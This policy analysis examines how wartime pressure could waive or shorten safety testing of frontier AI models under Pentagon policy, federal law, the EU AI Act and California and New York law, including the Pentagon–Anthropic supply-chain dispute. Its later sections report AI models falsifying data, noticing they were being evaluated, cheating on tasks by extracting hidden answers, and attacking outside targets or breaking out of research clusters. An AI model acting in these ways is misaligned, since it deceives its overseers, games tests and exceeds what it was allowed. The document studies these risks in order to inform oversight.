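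In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's operational test office to shrink from 94 staff to 46. The office judges whether weapons work in realistic conditions, and it reports to Congress as well as to the secretary. The next year's budget request proposed cutting its funding by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). An official can withdraw a waiver in a day, but an office that has lost its experienced testers would probably take longer to recover than a short war would last.

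Congress has required some testing by statute, and the board cannot waive it. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) describes a provision of the 2026 defense act under which the Pentagon must assess every major AI system it uses. But Congress left the standards to the department, which has until June 2027 to write the assessment framework and until January 2028 to finish the assessments. A system also counts as major only if at least 500 people in the department use it each year, so the requirement might not cover a powerful model that 50 planners or hackers used in a war.

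### Autonomous weapons and urgent military need

The Pentagon's best-known waiver of this kind is in its policy on autonomous weapons, *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023). The policy defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human intervention. Section 3 requires realistic testing of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, including a search for unexpected behaviour. Section 4 adds a senior review for most fully autonomous weapons, in which three top officials must approve the weapon before formal development and three must approve it again before troops receive it.

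Any of the four officials who share these reviews may ask the deputy secretary to waive the review "in cases of urgent military need". The waiver clause does not cover the testing in Section 3, so the service that owned the weapon would still have to test it. But the reviewers also verify, before fielding, that the tests assessed the weapon under realistic conditions, and after a waiver they would not have to do so. The directive does not define urgent need or limit how long a waiver lasts.

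Congress's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061* now requires the secretary to notify the defense committees within 30 days of any waiver under the directive, and to give the reason, the weapon and the expected duration. In a six-week war, notice of a waiver signed after day 12 would not be due until the fighting had ended. Basumallik and colleagues propose that Congress also be notified when a waiver outlasts its expected duration, because it could otherwise continue for years unnoticed.

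The Barrier Removal Board's power over non-statutory requirements may create a larger gap. The directive is department policy rather than statute, so that power appears to reach the testing in Section 3 as well. If the board used it, the department's lawyers could argue that the board's action was not a waiver "under" the directive and that Congress need not be told. Nobody is known to have tried this. A defense bill that a Senate committee approved in June 2026 would close most of the gap by writing the review and testing criteria into law. The bill does not mention the existing waiver, so it is unclear whether that waiver would survive.

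For frontier models, the directive's exemptions probably matter more than its waiver. The directive does not apply to cyber capabilities, unarmed vehicles or anything that is not a weapon system. In a war over Taiwan, the armed forces would probably use a frontier model to find flaws in Chinese software, sort intelligence and draft plans, and the directive would not require testing for any of these uses. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) points out that the directive is also unclear about AI agents that propose or carry out several steps of an operation.

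The same article shows that a small change might turn a weapon that does not need senior review into one that does. Anduril, an American arms company, makes Altius drones that can recognize and track targets by themselves. In a 2023 interview, its chief executive said that an operator still had to decide whether to attack. Removing that step might require only a change in procedure or software. The directive requires senior approval for such a change, but an urgent-need waiver removes that requirement.

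### Rules for urgent fielding

Federal law also has a general procedure for equipment that troops need urgently, whether or not it involves AI. The defense secretary must determine in writing that a deficiency has caused casualties or is likely to, or that it meets one of a few similar conditions. A senior official can then set aside laws and regulations on testing and contracting. Normally, a major weapons programme cannot go into full production until it has completed operational tests, but officials can use this procedure to waive such requirements without a new act of Congress.

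The equipment still goes through an operational assessment, and the official who decides whether to deploy it must be told of its known deficiencies, although the procedure cannot require that any deficiency determine the decision. The acquisition must return to the normal system within two years. Like an emergency drug authorization, the procedure lowers the standard of evidence but keeps the duty to look for defects. But it was written for items such as armour and jammers, whose failures mainly harm the people who use them. A frontier model could harm people far from the battlefield, and the procedure does not require the official to weigh that risk.

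### What changed in June 2026

President Biden's national security memorandum of October 2024, NSM-25, came with a framework for military and intelligence use of AI. The framework banned some uses and required testing and risk assessment for others it called high-impact. A department's chief AI officer could waive those requirements in writing.

On June 5, 2026, President Trump replaced these rules with the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which rescinds NSM-25 and its associated guidance, including the waiver. Agencies must now carry out "rigorous security and functionality measures", including testing, to ensure that AI systems are reliable and secure. The memorandum leaves the details to later documents. Officials had 90 days to write a governance policy and update Directive 3000.09, and 120 days to submit standard testing methods for review. Parts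 of these documents may be classified, and the agencies that must follow the rules are largely the ones writing them.

NSPM-11 contains no waiver for testing, only one for contracts. Agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, but an agency head may make an exception for up to a year and must report it to the White House within 30 days. One permitted reason for an exception is an arrangement for testing. By contrast, the directive on autonomous weapons sets no time limit on waiving a review.

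Another provision could make postponing tests more dangerous. Agencies must ensure that no company can disable an AI system that the armed forces depend on, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. This is meant to prevent a supplier from switching off a model during a battle. But a developer that postpones tests relies on being able to withdraw or repair the model if the results are bad, and for military users the government would now make that decision.

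*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), a separate order signed three days earlier and numbered EO 14409, lets developers voluntarily show the government models with advanced cyber capabilities before releasing them. Section 3(c) states that nothing in that part of the order authorizes a mandatory licence or clearance for new models, so there is no testing requirement to waive. The only earlier federal rule of this kind, in Biden's October 2023 executive order, required developers of the largest models to report their red-teaming results. Trump revoked it on his first day back in office.

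The National Security Agency (NSA), which runs US signals intelligence, uses a classified benchmark to decide which models EO 14409 covers. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the standard and judges models against it, with no outside expert able to catch its errors. The paper proposes that federally funded research centres, which already have secure facilities, act as assessors. The lack of an outside check would be more serious in a war, because the NSA could raise the threshold so that fewer models counted, and the public would have no way of knowing.

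### The argument over speed

Hegseth justifies all this by arguing that delay is itself dangerous. In the SpaceX speech he called barriers to testing, contracting and data sharing "operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences". The department made the same argument in October 2026, when he issued a directive on counter-drone weapons. A spokesperson said the task force responsible "will not accept a slow-moving bureaucracy when faced with a fast-moving threat" (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*). If drones are killing soldiers now, a defence that works most of the time may well be better than waiting until next year for a proven one.

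The argument is also persuasive for some AI rules. When one office has already approved a model's security, repeating the review at a second office may add months and find little. In his memo, Hegseth asks for these approvals to carry over, which would reduce safety much less than skipping a test that nobody has done. The board also cannot waive requirements set by Congress.

Critics answer that a rule stops working when the people it slows down can set it aside. Each programme then negotiates its own testing, and the programmes with the most powerful backers are the most likely to avoid it, though they may also be the riskiest. Basumallik and colleagues write that the January memo "seemingly prized speed above all else". They contrast the memo with the 2026 defense act's provision on the security of AI systems, which requires the Pentagon to weigh the drawbacks of slowing AI down against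 the benefit of reducing risk.

Observers disagree about whether the June documents changed course. In *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, Klare (2026) sees a more cautious approach, citing the new language on testing and the administration's worries about models that get around their restrictions. The privacy group EPIC took the opposite view in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), which criticizes the memorandum for paying "lip service" to constitutional rights. Klare is right that the wording on testing is firmer than in January, but whether it changes anything depends on which testing methods agencies adopt and whether the board may waive them.

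The defenders' argument justifies shorter tests when delay would cause deaths, and a war over Taiwan would produce many such cases. It does not justify letting a board drop tests without recording which ones, or applying the standard before a war. A department that already weighs risks as if it were at war has fewer checks left to relax when a war starts, and no obvious time to restore them.

### The European Union

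The EU's AI Act has both an exemption and something like a waiver, but neither fits frontier models well. Article 2(3) exempts AI systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so the Act still covers systems that also have civilian uses.

The military and national-security exemption in Article 2 of the EU AI Act refers to AI "systems", whereas the duties to evaluate and red-team the most capable AI fall on providers of the general-purpose "models" on which others build systems. The research exclusions in the same article refer to "AI systems or AI models", which suggests that the drafters mentioned models when they meant to include them. On this reading, a European army's targeting system would be exempt, but the company that supplied the underlying model would still have to evaluate that model if it also sold it to the public. A model built only for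 one country's armed forces is a harder case, because Article 2 also protects member states' powers over national security and such a model might never go on the market.

Article 46 of the EU AI Act allows authorities to approve a specific high-risk system for use before its normal assessment is complete, for exceptional reasons that include public security and the protection of life. High-risk systems include some of those used in policing, border control and critical infrastructure. The permission is temporary, and the assessment must continue. In an urgent case, police or civil protection authorities can start using the system and request permission afterwards, but if it is refused they must stop immediately and discard the results.

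The derogation in Article 46 of the EU AI Act does not cover general-purpose models. It suspends the assessment procedure for high-risk systems, and the duties on models are in a different part of the Act. A developer in a hurry could not use it to skip its evaluations. The developer could release the model in the United States first and in Europe later, or hope for leniency from the European Commission, which may, but need not, fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

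### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) lets large developers choose their own tests but requires them to publish and follow a safety framework and summarize their test results. A developer that makes a material change to its framework has 30 days to publish the new version and explain the change. It could therefore remove a slow test at the start of a war and tell the public a month later. These duties cover only developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and the maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is small for companies of that size.

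The act has no clause that suspends it in an emergency, but it makes some allowances for national security. Developers may redact published documents for that reason, as long as they describe and justify the redactions as far as they can. The definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity by the federal government. The act also does not apply to the extent that it strictly conflicts with a federal contract. If a Pentagon contract forbade a developer to publish certain results, it would probably override, without California's consent, the duty to publish them.

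New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Amendments agreed with the governor removed that ban and brought the law close to California's, which also mainly requires publication and incident reports. The New York law has no general wartime exception. A president cannot waive either state's law by memo, but Congress could override both. Basumallik and colleagues noted in July that the 2027 defense bill might include such an override, after negotiators dropped one from the previous year's bill.

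### Which tests could go first

The table sorts the main checks by what it would take to drop them.

| Check | Source of the duty | What it would take to drop it |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon tests of a commercial model before use | Department policy | A board waiver or a new policy |
| Senior review of an autonomous weapon | Directive 3000.09 | The deputy secretary's waiver |
| Tests of an autonomous weapon | Directive 3000.09 | A revised directive, or probably a board waiver |
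| Operational tests of major weapons | Federal statute | An act of Congress, or the urgent fielding procedure |
| Assessment of the Pentagon's major AI systems | Federal statute, from 2028 | An act of Congress |
| Evaluation and red-teaming of the most capable models | EU AI Act | New EU legislation, or weak enforcement |
| Publication of frameworks and test summaries | California law, and New York's from 2027 | State or federal legislation, or in California a conflicting federal contract |
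| Government access to a model before release | None (voluntary under EO 14409) | A decision by the developer or the government |
| Staged deployment, pauses and long laboratory studies | None, beyond the developer's own framework | A decision by the developer |

Officials could drop the Pentagon's own checks, which apply most directly to AI used in combat, within days. The tests required by statute would last longer, but they mostly concern weapons, and Congress wrote few of them with frontier models in mind. The EU's requirements for developers are the strongest legal protection against harm to the public from a new model, but they depend on an American developer wanting to sell it in Europe during the war.

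The tests that would take longest to run have the least legal protection. No US law requires an eight-week biology study or a gradual release unless the developer has promised one in its framework. Even then, California requires only that the developer keep the promise or change it openly. If the federal government asked for a frontier model a month early and the developer agreed, the developer would not need a waiver, so there would be nothing to report to Congress.

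## Whether a government could force a developer to drop safeguards

If a developer refused to hand over a model before testing was finished, the US government could try to persuade it, demand different contract terms, exclude it from government business, or order it by law to comply. In early 2026 the Pentagon used or threatened all four against Anthropic in a dispute over what the armed forces could do with Claude, though nobody asked Anthropic to test less.

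### The dispute over Claude

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, on looser terms than ordinary customers. By January 2026 those terms allowed military users to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations with it, but still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare". According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these limits and could not see how the Pentagon used the model.

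In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses", and Hegseth's January 2026 memo made such terms standard in AI contracts. The Pentagon held that a supplier should not have a veto over lawful military decisions. Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict* quotes the Pentagon's spokesman as saying it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which is illegal, or in weapons that operate without human involvement. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept the ones on those two uses. Amodei argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare, and that existing law had not anticipated the surveillance AI makes possible.

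On February 24, Hegseth gave Amodei until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. Otherwise, the Pentagon would label Anthropic a supply chain risk and cut it off from government work, or it might use the Defense Production Act to force the company to provide Claude without the restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that the company is a danger and the second that it is essential.

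Amodei publicly refused on February 26. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and about an hour later Hegseth announced the label and told military contractors to end all commercial activity with the company. Within hours OpenAI announced a deal to supply its models for classified networks. Amodei described the "safety layer" in that deal as "safety theater" in a leaked internal memo.

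The government still wanted Anthropic's technology. Hegseth formally approved the label on March 3. The next day, the official who had written the memo justifying it emailed Amodei about a possible contract, saying "we are very close here". In April, White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on Claude Mythos.

### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth relied on two procurement laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts. On March 26, Judge Rita Lin in California suspended the measures, 17 days after Anthropic filed its case there. On August 27 she ruled them unlawful retaliation for the company's public criticism. The Pentagon's memo had cited Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press", and Trump and Hegseth had announced the punishment before the formal process began. Lin also found that one of the laws covers only sabotage or subversion by an adversary, and that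 Anthropic could not access, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon had it.

The federal appeals court in Washington ruled the other way on September 25, under a broader law from 2018. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the 2–1 majority held that a supplier can be a risk if it may "manipulate" a product to deny some function, whatever its motive. The judges accepted that Anthropic's advocacy was protected speech, but found that the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing a contract term.

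On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) reports that the request was still pending on November 20 and thinks the court will probably grant it, because it has reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018. For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and out of the work contractors do for the Pentagon. Judge Lin's ruling set aside the wider ban on contractors doing unrelated business with Anthropic.

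### Limits on use and limits on testing

The two prohibitions restricted what a customer could do with a finished model, so removing them would not have shortened any of Anthropic's evaluations or changed Claude's weights. The dispute also did not affect the Pentagon's own testing. Before the Pentagon approves a new Claude model for use, it and outside cloud companies test the model's security and behaviour without Anthropic's supervision.

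But Anthropic based its limit on autonomous warfare partly on what it had learned from testing Claude. A government that overrode such a limit would be accepting a risk that the developer had found too high, rather than skipping a test.

The appeals court's reasoning could also apply to safeguards trained into the model. When Anthropic said that it had no "kill switch", the majority answered that the company shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and that the Pentagon will need new versions. A developer that trained its next model to refuse certain military requests might therefore count as a supply chain risk. Delivering late because of safety tests would be a weaker ground for the label, since a delay is not obviously a form of manipulation.

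The dissenting judge, Karen Henderson, thought the law covered only deliberate subversion through deception. She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label. The technology trade association CCIA similarly called the law a potentially coercive tool in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). On the other side, Thayer argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (2026) that a military cannot plan around a supplier that reserves control over lawful uses of a vital product. That is a good reason to choose another supplier, but not to make contractors stop unrelated business with the first one.

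### What pressure could do without an order

A government would leave the least trace by persuading a developer to drop safeguards. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some of its prompts, and Anthropic worked with the agency to make the model usable for its mission. The change was reasonable for a legitimate customer and needed no legal threat. In a war, an official might similarly show a developer's executives intelligence about a Chinese model and ask for their next model a month early. Executives who wanted their country to win might well agree.

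A contract could set a delivery date too early for a slow safety test to finish, or specify a version of the model that refuses fewer requests. The developer could decline, but a competitor might accept. By late February 2026, Anthropic was the only company among its peers not supplying its technology to a new internal military network, according to AP's *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum* (2026).

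Exclusion does not force a developer to drop its safeguards. Anthropic kept its two restrictions and lost the customer. It told the court in California that the full set of measures could cost it billions of dollars in 2026 revenue, and the risk of similar losses may influence other companies. Exclusion could also leave the armed forces with a less careful supplier.

Excluding a developer deprives the government of its product, which weakens exclusion as a wartime threat. The Pentagon allowed 180 days for removing Claude from its systems, about four times the length of a six-week war. If a developer had the best model and the armed forces depended on it, officials would have more reason to compel the company than to exclude it.

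### The Defense Production Act

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, during the Korean War, to let the president direct private industry for national defence. *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026) explains the relevant powers, which are in Title I. A priority order requires a company to fill the government's order before those of other customers. The Pentagon uses these orders regularly, including for software. The president can also require a company to accept a contract, and can "allocate materials, services, and facilities" on whatever conditions he considers necessary. The government used allocation to ration metals during the Korean War but has rarely used it since, so courts have had few chances to rule on the limits of that power.

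All but a few provisions of the Act were due to expire on September 30, 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). Three weeks later the Energy Department was still announcing projects under it, according to Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026). This suggests that the Act remains in force, although the projects rely on its funding powers rather than Title I. If Title I had lapsed, Congress could probably restore it quickly in a war. In April a House committee voted 41 to 0 for a bill to renew and revise the Act.

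Rozenshtein thinks the legal answer depends on whether the government is demanding an existing product or a new one. If the government demanded Claude without the contractual limits on use, it could argue that this is the same model on different terms, and that the allocation power covers terms. Anthropic could argue that the limits are part of the service and that it sells no version without them. By default, the regulations let a company reject a priority order from a buyer who will not meet its "regularly established terms of sale or payment", but the Commerce Department can direct otherwise. Rozenshtein thinks the breadth of the allocation power slightly favours the government.

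An order to retrain a model without its safeguards would be harder to defend, because the result looks much more like a new product. The government could point out that the Act's definition of services includes developing critical technology, and some agencies already believe they can force companies to accept contracts for things they do not ordinarily make. But the Act does not clearly say this, and the Supreme Court has recently been sceptical of claims to sweeping powers based on ambiguous laws. In 2016 a New York judge refused to make Apple help the FBI unlock an iPhone, but the FBI was relying on a much vaguer law, so an order under the Act would have a stronger legal basis.

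The developer could also argue that choosing how a model responds is a form of expression, so forced retraining would compel the company to express values it rejects. Courts have not settled this question. The argument would be weak against an order for early delivery, which would not dictate how the model responds.

### Demanding a model that is still in testing

The government might be able to demand an existing model instead of ordering a developer to retrain one. Developers already make "helpful-only" versions for testing, though they do not normally sell them. A version that the company already gives some customers, such as Claude Mythos 5.1, would be even easier to demand, because the Pentagon could argue that it was only asking for the same access.

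A developer would have a better case for withholding a model that was still in testing. By default it can reject an order for "an item not supplied", and nobody outside the company would have the model yet. This argument would weaken once the company gave partners early access, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. The Commerce Department could override the default here too.

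The order could force a developer to cut safety tests without mentioning them, by setting an early delivery date. The Congressional Research Service notes that the regulations allow the government to specify delivery dates. If the government demanded a model in four weeks and the developer had planned eight weeks of tests, the developer would have to drop some of them to meet the date. The regulations require a company to refuse a date it cannot meet and offer the earliest one it can. The two sides would then argue over whether unfinished safety tests make a developer unable to deliver or merely unwilling.

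A company that ignored an order would risk criminal penalties. Rozenshtein expects it would comply under protest and ask a court for a temporary block, which can come within days. Handing over a model's weights would be hard to reverse, so even a ruling a week later might come too late. The final ruling in California came six months after the February announcements.

The Act does protect companies from liability for complying with an order, for example when they delay another customer's delivery, but this protection has limits. In the 1960s, the Act required chemical companies to fill the US military's orders for the herbicide Agent Orange. Veterans later sued the companies over its health effects, and the companies settled. In *Hercules v. United States* (1996), the Supreme Court held that the Act did not oblige the government to reimburse them. A developer worried about releasing an untested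 model would have good reason to demand a promise of reimbursement first.

The government may be able to make a developer drop safeguards just by threatening to use the Act. In February the Trump administration apparently gave up on invoking it within days and chose the supply chain label instead. But the law is uncertain enough that a company could reasonably prefer a quiet compromise to testing it in court, and the public might never learn what the company conceded.

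### Evidence from the war with Iran

The United States fought Iran in 2026, during the dispute. The military confirmed that it used advanced AI tools in the war and said that humans made the final decisions, but this account did not cover how the tools had been tested. No developer is known to have shortened its tests, weakened its safeguards or brought forward a release because of the war. That spring Anthropic held Claude Mythos Preview back from general release, an unusually cautious launch for the industry.

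The clearest documented change was the order to replace Claude. The Pentagon had to prepare other companies' models during a war, which could have led it to rush its own tests, but it has not published how long those tests took.

The war affected the courts more visibly. In the spring, the appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the supply chain label while it considered the case. The court weighed possible financial harm to one company against "judicial management" of how the Pentagon obtains vital AI "during an active military conflict", as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*. During a war with China, judges would probably be at least as reluctant to intervene.

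The war also led Trump to invoke the Defense Production Act in June, but he used it to replace depleted weapons stocks, according to The National's *Trump uses Cold War-era law to boost US weapon supplies* (2026).

The restraint that developers showed during the Iran war is weak evidence of how they would act in a war over Taiwan. Iran had no frontier developer, so nobody could argue for releasing an American model early to match an Iranian one, and the war did not threaten the supply of advanced chips. China has frontier developers, and a war over Taiwan would threaten the chip supply. Chinese hacking would also give the government an urgent reason to want the newest models for defence. However, American developers would worry more about theft, which might make them slower to share a new model outside the company.

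### Employees who refuse

An order under the Act binds a company, but its engineers can still resign. Resignations would matter most for retraining, which requires scarce skills and willing cooperation. They would hardly slow the handover of an existing model, because a few people can copy the weights.

Employees have changed a company's plans before. In 2018 thousands of Google workers protested against Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon, and Google let the contract lapse. The Pentagon continued the project with other companies. In the Anthropic case, 38 employees of major AI companies told the court in California that the government's measures would discourage professional debate about the technology's risks. Both happened when the United States was not fighting a major power. An attack on American forces might persuade many of the same people that they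 should help the military.

Employees who stayed would also find it harder to warn outsiders during a war, because the government would classify much of what they knew. A researcher who learned that the company had skipped a test for a military customer might commit a crime by telling an outside evaluator such as METR.

California protects safety staff who report a specific and substantial danger to the state's attorney general or to federal authorities. If the test results were classified, only officials with security clearance could lawfully hear the details, and some of those officials might work for the department that had asked for the model early.

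## What shortened testing in peacetime shows about wartime

Developers have sometimes hurried safety tests without a government order. In July 2024 the Washington Post, in an article carried by the Sun Journal, reported that OpenAI's leaders had set a May launch date for GPT-4o, the first big model to go through the company's new Preparedness Framework, and that the company had invited staff to a launch party before testing began. Testers then fitted the evaluations into a single week despite complaints from employees, and one person told the Post that "we basically failed at the process."

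A member of OpenAI's preparedness team gave a calmer account, saying that the timing had been "squeezed" but a week was enough to complete the tests. The team had rehearsed and had booked human evaluators in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. The company's leaders had also agreed that if the results were alarming, they would launch an earlier version that the team had already tested.

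Both accounts may be accurate. The schedule probably did more harm to the analysis than to the tests, since the team had to warn the Safety Advisory Group that it would have little time to study the results. Outsiders had to wait for the results until OpenAI's *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024) came out on August 8, about three months after the launch. OpenAI denied cutting corners and promised to allow more time in future.

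Less than a year later, the Financial Times' *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* (2025) suggested that the problem had grown. According to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*, evaluators had six months to test GPT-4 in 2023, but by 2025 they had days, sometimes less than a week. One current tester called this reckless. Former employees also complained that OpenAI tested "checkpoints", versions saved before training was complete, instead of the models it released.

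### How long testers have had

| Model | What the figure covers | Time |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (2023) | Safety testing before release | Six months |
| GPT-4o (2024) | OpenAI's Preparedness Framework evaluations | One week |
| OpenAI's models in early 2025 | Safety evaluators' time with a new model | Days |
| GPT-5 (2025) | METR's access before release | Four weeks |
| GPT-6 Astra (2026) | From OpenAI's public warning to release | 27 days |
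| GPT-6 Astra (2026) | Apollo Research's testing | Three days |

These figures measure different things, so they do not show a steady decline. The six months for GPT-4 probably included many kinds of work, whereas the week for GPT-4o covered one set of evaluations. The four weeks for GPT-5 measure how long METR had access to the model, not how many hours its staff spent on it. Showing that testing had shrunk would require comparing the same test on successive models.

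OpenAI's announcements imply that it tested Astra for at least about a month, although it paused some internal work on the model for part of that time. On August 7, OpenAI wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that evaluations over the previous few days had led it to conclude, the night before, that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability. It released the model on September 3.

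Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had a near-final version of the model for three days and could read its reasoning on only two of them. An outside evaluator can therefore get less than a week even when the company itself tests for a month.

### Does automation explain the shorter tests?

OpenAI replied in 2025 that automation let it test faster. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* reported that Johannes Heidecke, then in charge of the company's safety systems, said it had found "a good balance" between speed and thoroughness. Testing can be shortened without becoming less thorough if automation does the same work in less time.

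Apollo's three days of testing Astra support this up to a point. Apollo ran Astra 10,000 times on a single simulated research task, and it falsified data in 17 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol had done so in 36 of 100. Apollo then ran Astra 20,000 more times with a prompt that explained the harm false data would do, and it falsified nothing. By the 3/n rule, this puts the rate under those conditions below about 1 in 6,700. A team working by hand could not have completed that many runs in three days, and probably not in six months.

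But according to OpenAI, Apollo did not think the low rates were substantial evidence about Astra's alignment, because the testing period was short and Astra's reasoning contained mentions of being evaluated. These appeared in 41% of samples at one high reasoning setting and 51% at the highest. More runs would not have solved this second problem, and experiments that might solve it are hard to devise in three days.

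METR (2026) had a different problem in June 2026, when it tried to measure the length of software tasks GPT-5.6 Sol could complete. It detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The result depended heavily on how METR detected and counted such attempts, so METR had more work to do after running the test. By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) were warning in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities relevant to AI research were also becoming harder to measure.

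Fixing safeguards and checking the fixes is also hard to speed up. When UK AISI examined GPT-5.5 in April 2026, its experts needed six hours to find a universal jailbreak, one that works across many kinds of request. OpenAI made changes and reported that its own outside red-teamers had confirmed the final safeguards blocked all the serious jailbreaks they had verified. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) points out that UK AISI could not properly check the final version. Lack of time may not have been the reason, but retesting comes last in the schedule, so it is the easiest round to drop when the launch date is fixed.

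The complaint about checkpoints is weaker. A former technical employee told the Financial Times that releasing a different model from the one evaluated was "bad practice", as relayed by Outsource Accelerator. OpenAI answered that its checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models, according to The Decoder. Testing an earlier version for three weeks may well be better than testing the final one for three days, provided the results are far from any dangerous threshold. But for a model as close to a threshold as Astra was in August, a small difference between versions could matter a great deal.

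Automation therefore explains some of the shortening. It makes tests faster to run, but has done much less to speed up interpreting odd results, fixing problems and checking the fixes. Those tasks seem to be growing as models get better at recognizing and gaming tests.

UK AISI's work on Astra shows how long it can take to interpret a test result. Before the release, the institute put the model in simulated hacking exercises where someone appeared to have left internet access on by mistake. Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out. OpenAI included a summary in its system card, and UK AISI's own account, *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), came out 25 days after the release. When the public began using Astra, UK AISI was still investigating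 whether the model had attacked only because it realized the exercise was a simulation, which determines how alarming the result is.

### When developers slowed down

Developers have also delayed, restricted or abandoned releases for safety reasons. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI postponed a model with downloadable weights for the second time in four weeks. According to Particle.news' *OpenAI Indefinitely Delays Open-Weight Model Launch*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the company needed more time to review high-risk areas and that nobody can recall weights once they are public. The Chinese company Moonshot released a strong competing model, Kimi K2, that same week, but this did not make OpenAI hurry. OpenAI may have had other motives for the delay, such as wanting a better model to compete with Kimi K2.

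Anthropic's decision in April 2026 to limit Claude Mythos Preview to selected organizations was a bigger commercial sacrifice, because it withheld its best model from most of its customers. This did not stop OpenAI from releasing GPT-5.5 to the public that same month, although UK AISI's tests suggested that the model was nearly as good at cyberattacks as Mythos. OpenAI relied on refusals and filters instead, and gave vetted users wider access.

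By September the practice had spread. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were all reserving their most permissive cyber versions for vetted users, as Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra* notes. Such a restriction can also serve a national interest. Transformer reported that central banks and intelligence agencies outside the United States worried that limited access to Mythos had put them at a disadvantage. A wartime government might be glad to keep a powerful model away from the general public, as long as its own agencies could use it. (The National Security Agency was reportedly using Mythos Preview even while the Pentagon called Anthropic a supply chain risk.)

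OpenAI's slowdown in August 2026 is the best-documented case. It followed a July incident in which OpenAI's models broke into the AI company Hugging Face and got into four other services, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI immediately stopped running its frontier models in research clusters where they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet, then reviewed the affected work case by case. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks, for two weeks. Smaller training runs and evaluations continued while the largest run was on hold. OpenAI also expanded its automated monitoring of models' internal activity, reasoning and actions. When the monitoring detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected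 to pause the work if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

OpenAI wrote that the security work had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". It estimated that monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing power as the models being monitored. A company with a fixed supply of chips could therefore get about a fifth more work from its models by switching the monitoring off. In a war over Taiwan, many developers might be short of chips.

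OpenAI's competitors did not join the pause. Anthropic said its own guardrails prevented the kind of behaviour that might require one, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). The federal government did not object publicly. A White House official said only that OpenAI had voluntarily informed the administration of the delay, as Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported. During a war, officials would learn from a similar notice that a model they might want would be late.

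Tests may also have stopped a release altogether. In late September, OpenAI reportedly dropped plans to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October after internal testing found problems with safety, alignment and how the model handled authorization, according to Gizchina's *OpenAI Drops GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Plans Over Safety Concerns* (2026). The coverage relies on a Wall Street Journal report. Sunil (2026), in *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety concerns*, described a cancellation, while Hale (2026), in *OpenAI pulls new AI model release following widespread security worries*, expected a delay. OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on November 17, seven weeks after the reported decision.

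### How far the record can be trusted

Most of this evidence concerns one company, and much of it came from people with a stake in the story. Employees who thought a launch was rushed spoke to reporters anonymously. Companies announced their own pauses, which make them look responsible. Neither group would have much reason to publicize a release with adequate but unremarkable testing, so the public record probably exaggerates both the haste and the caution.

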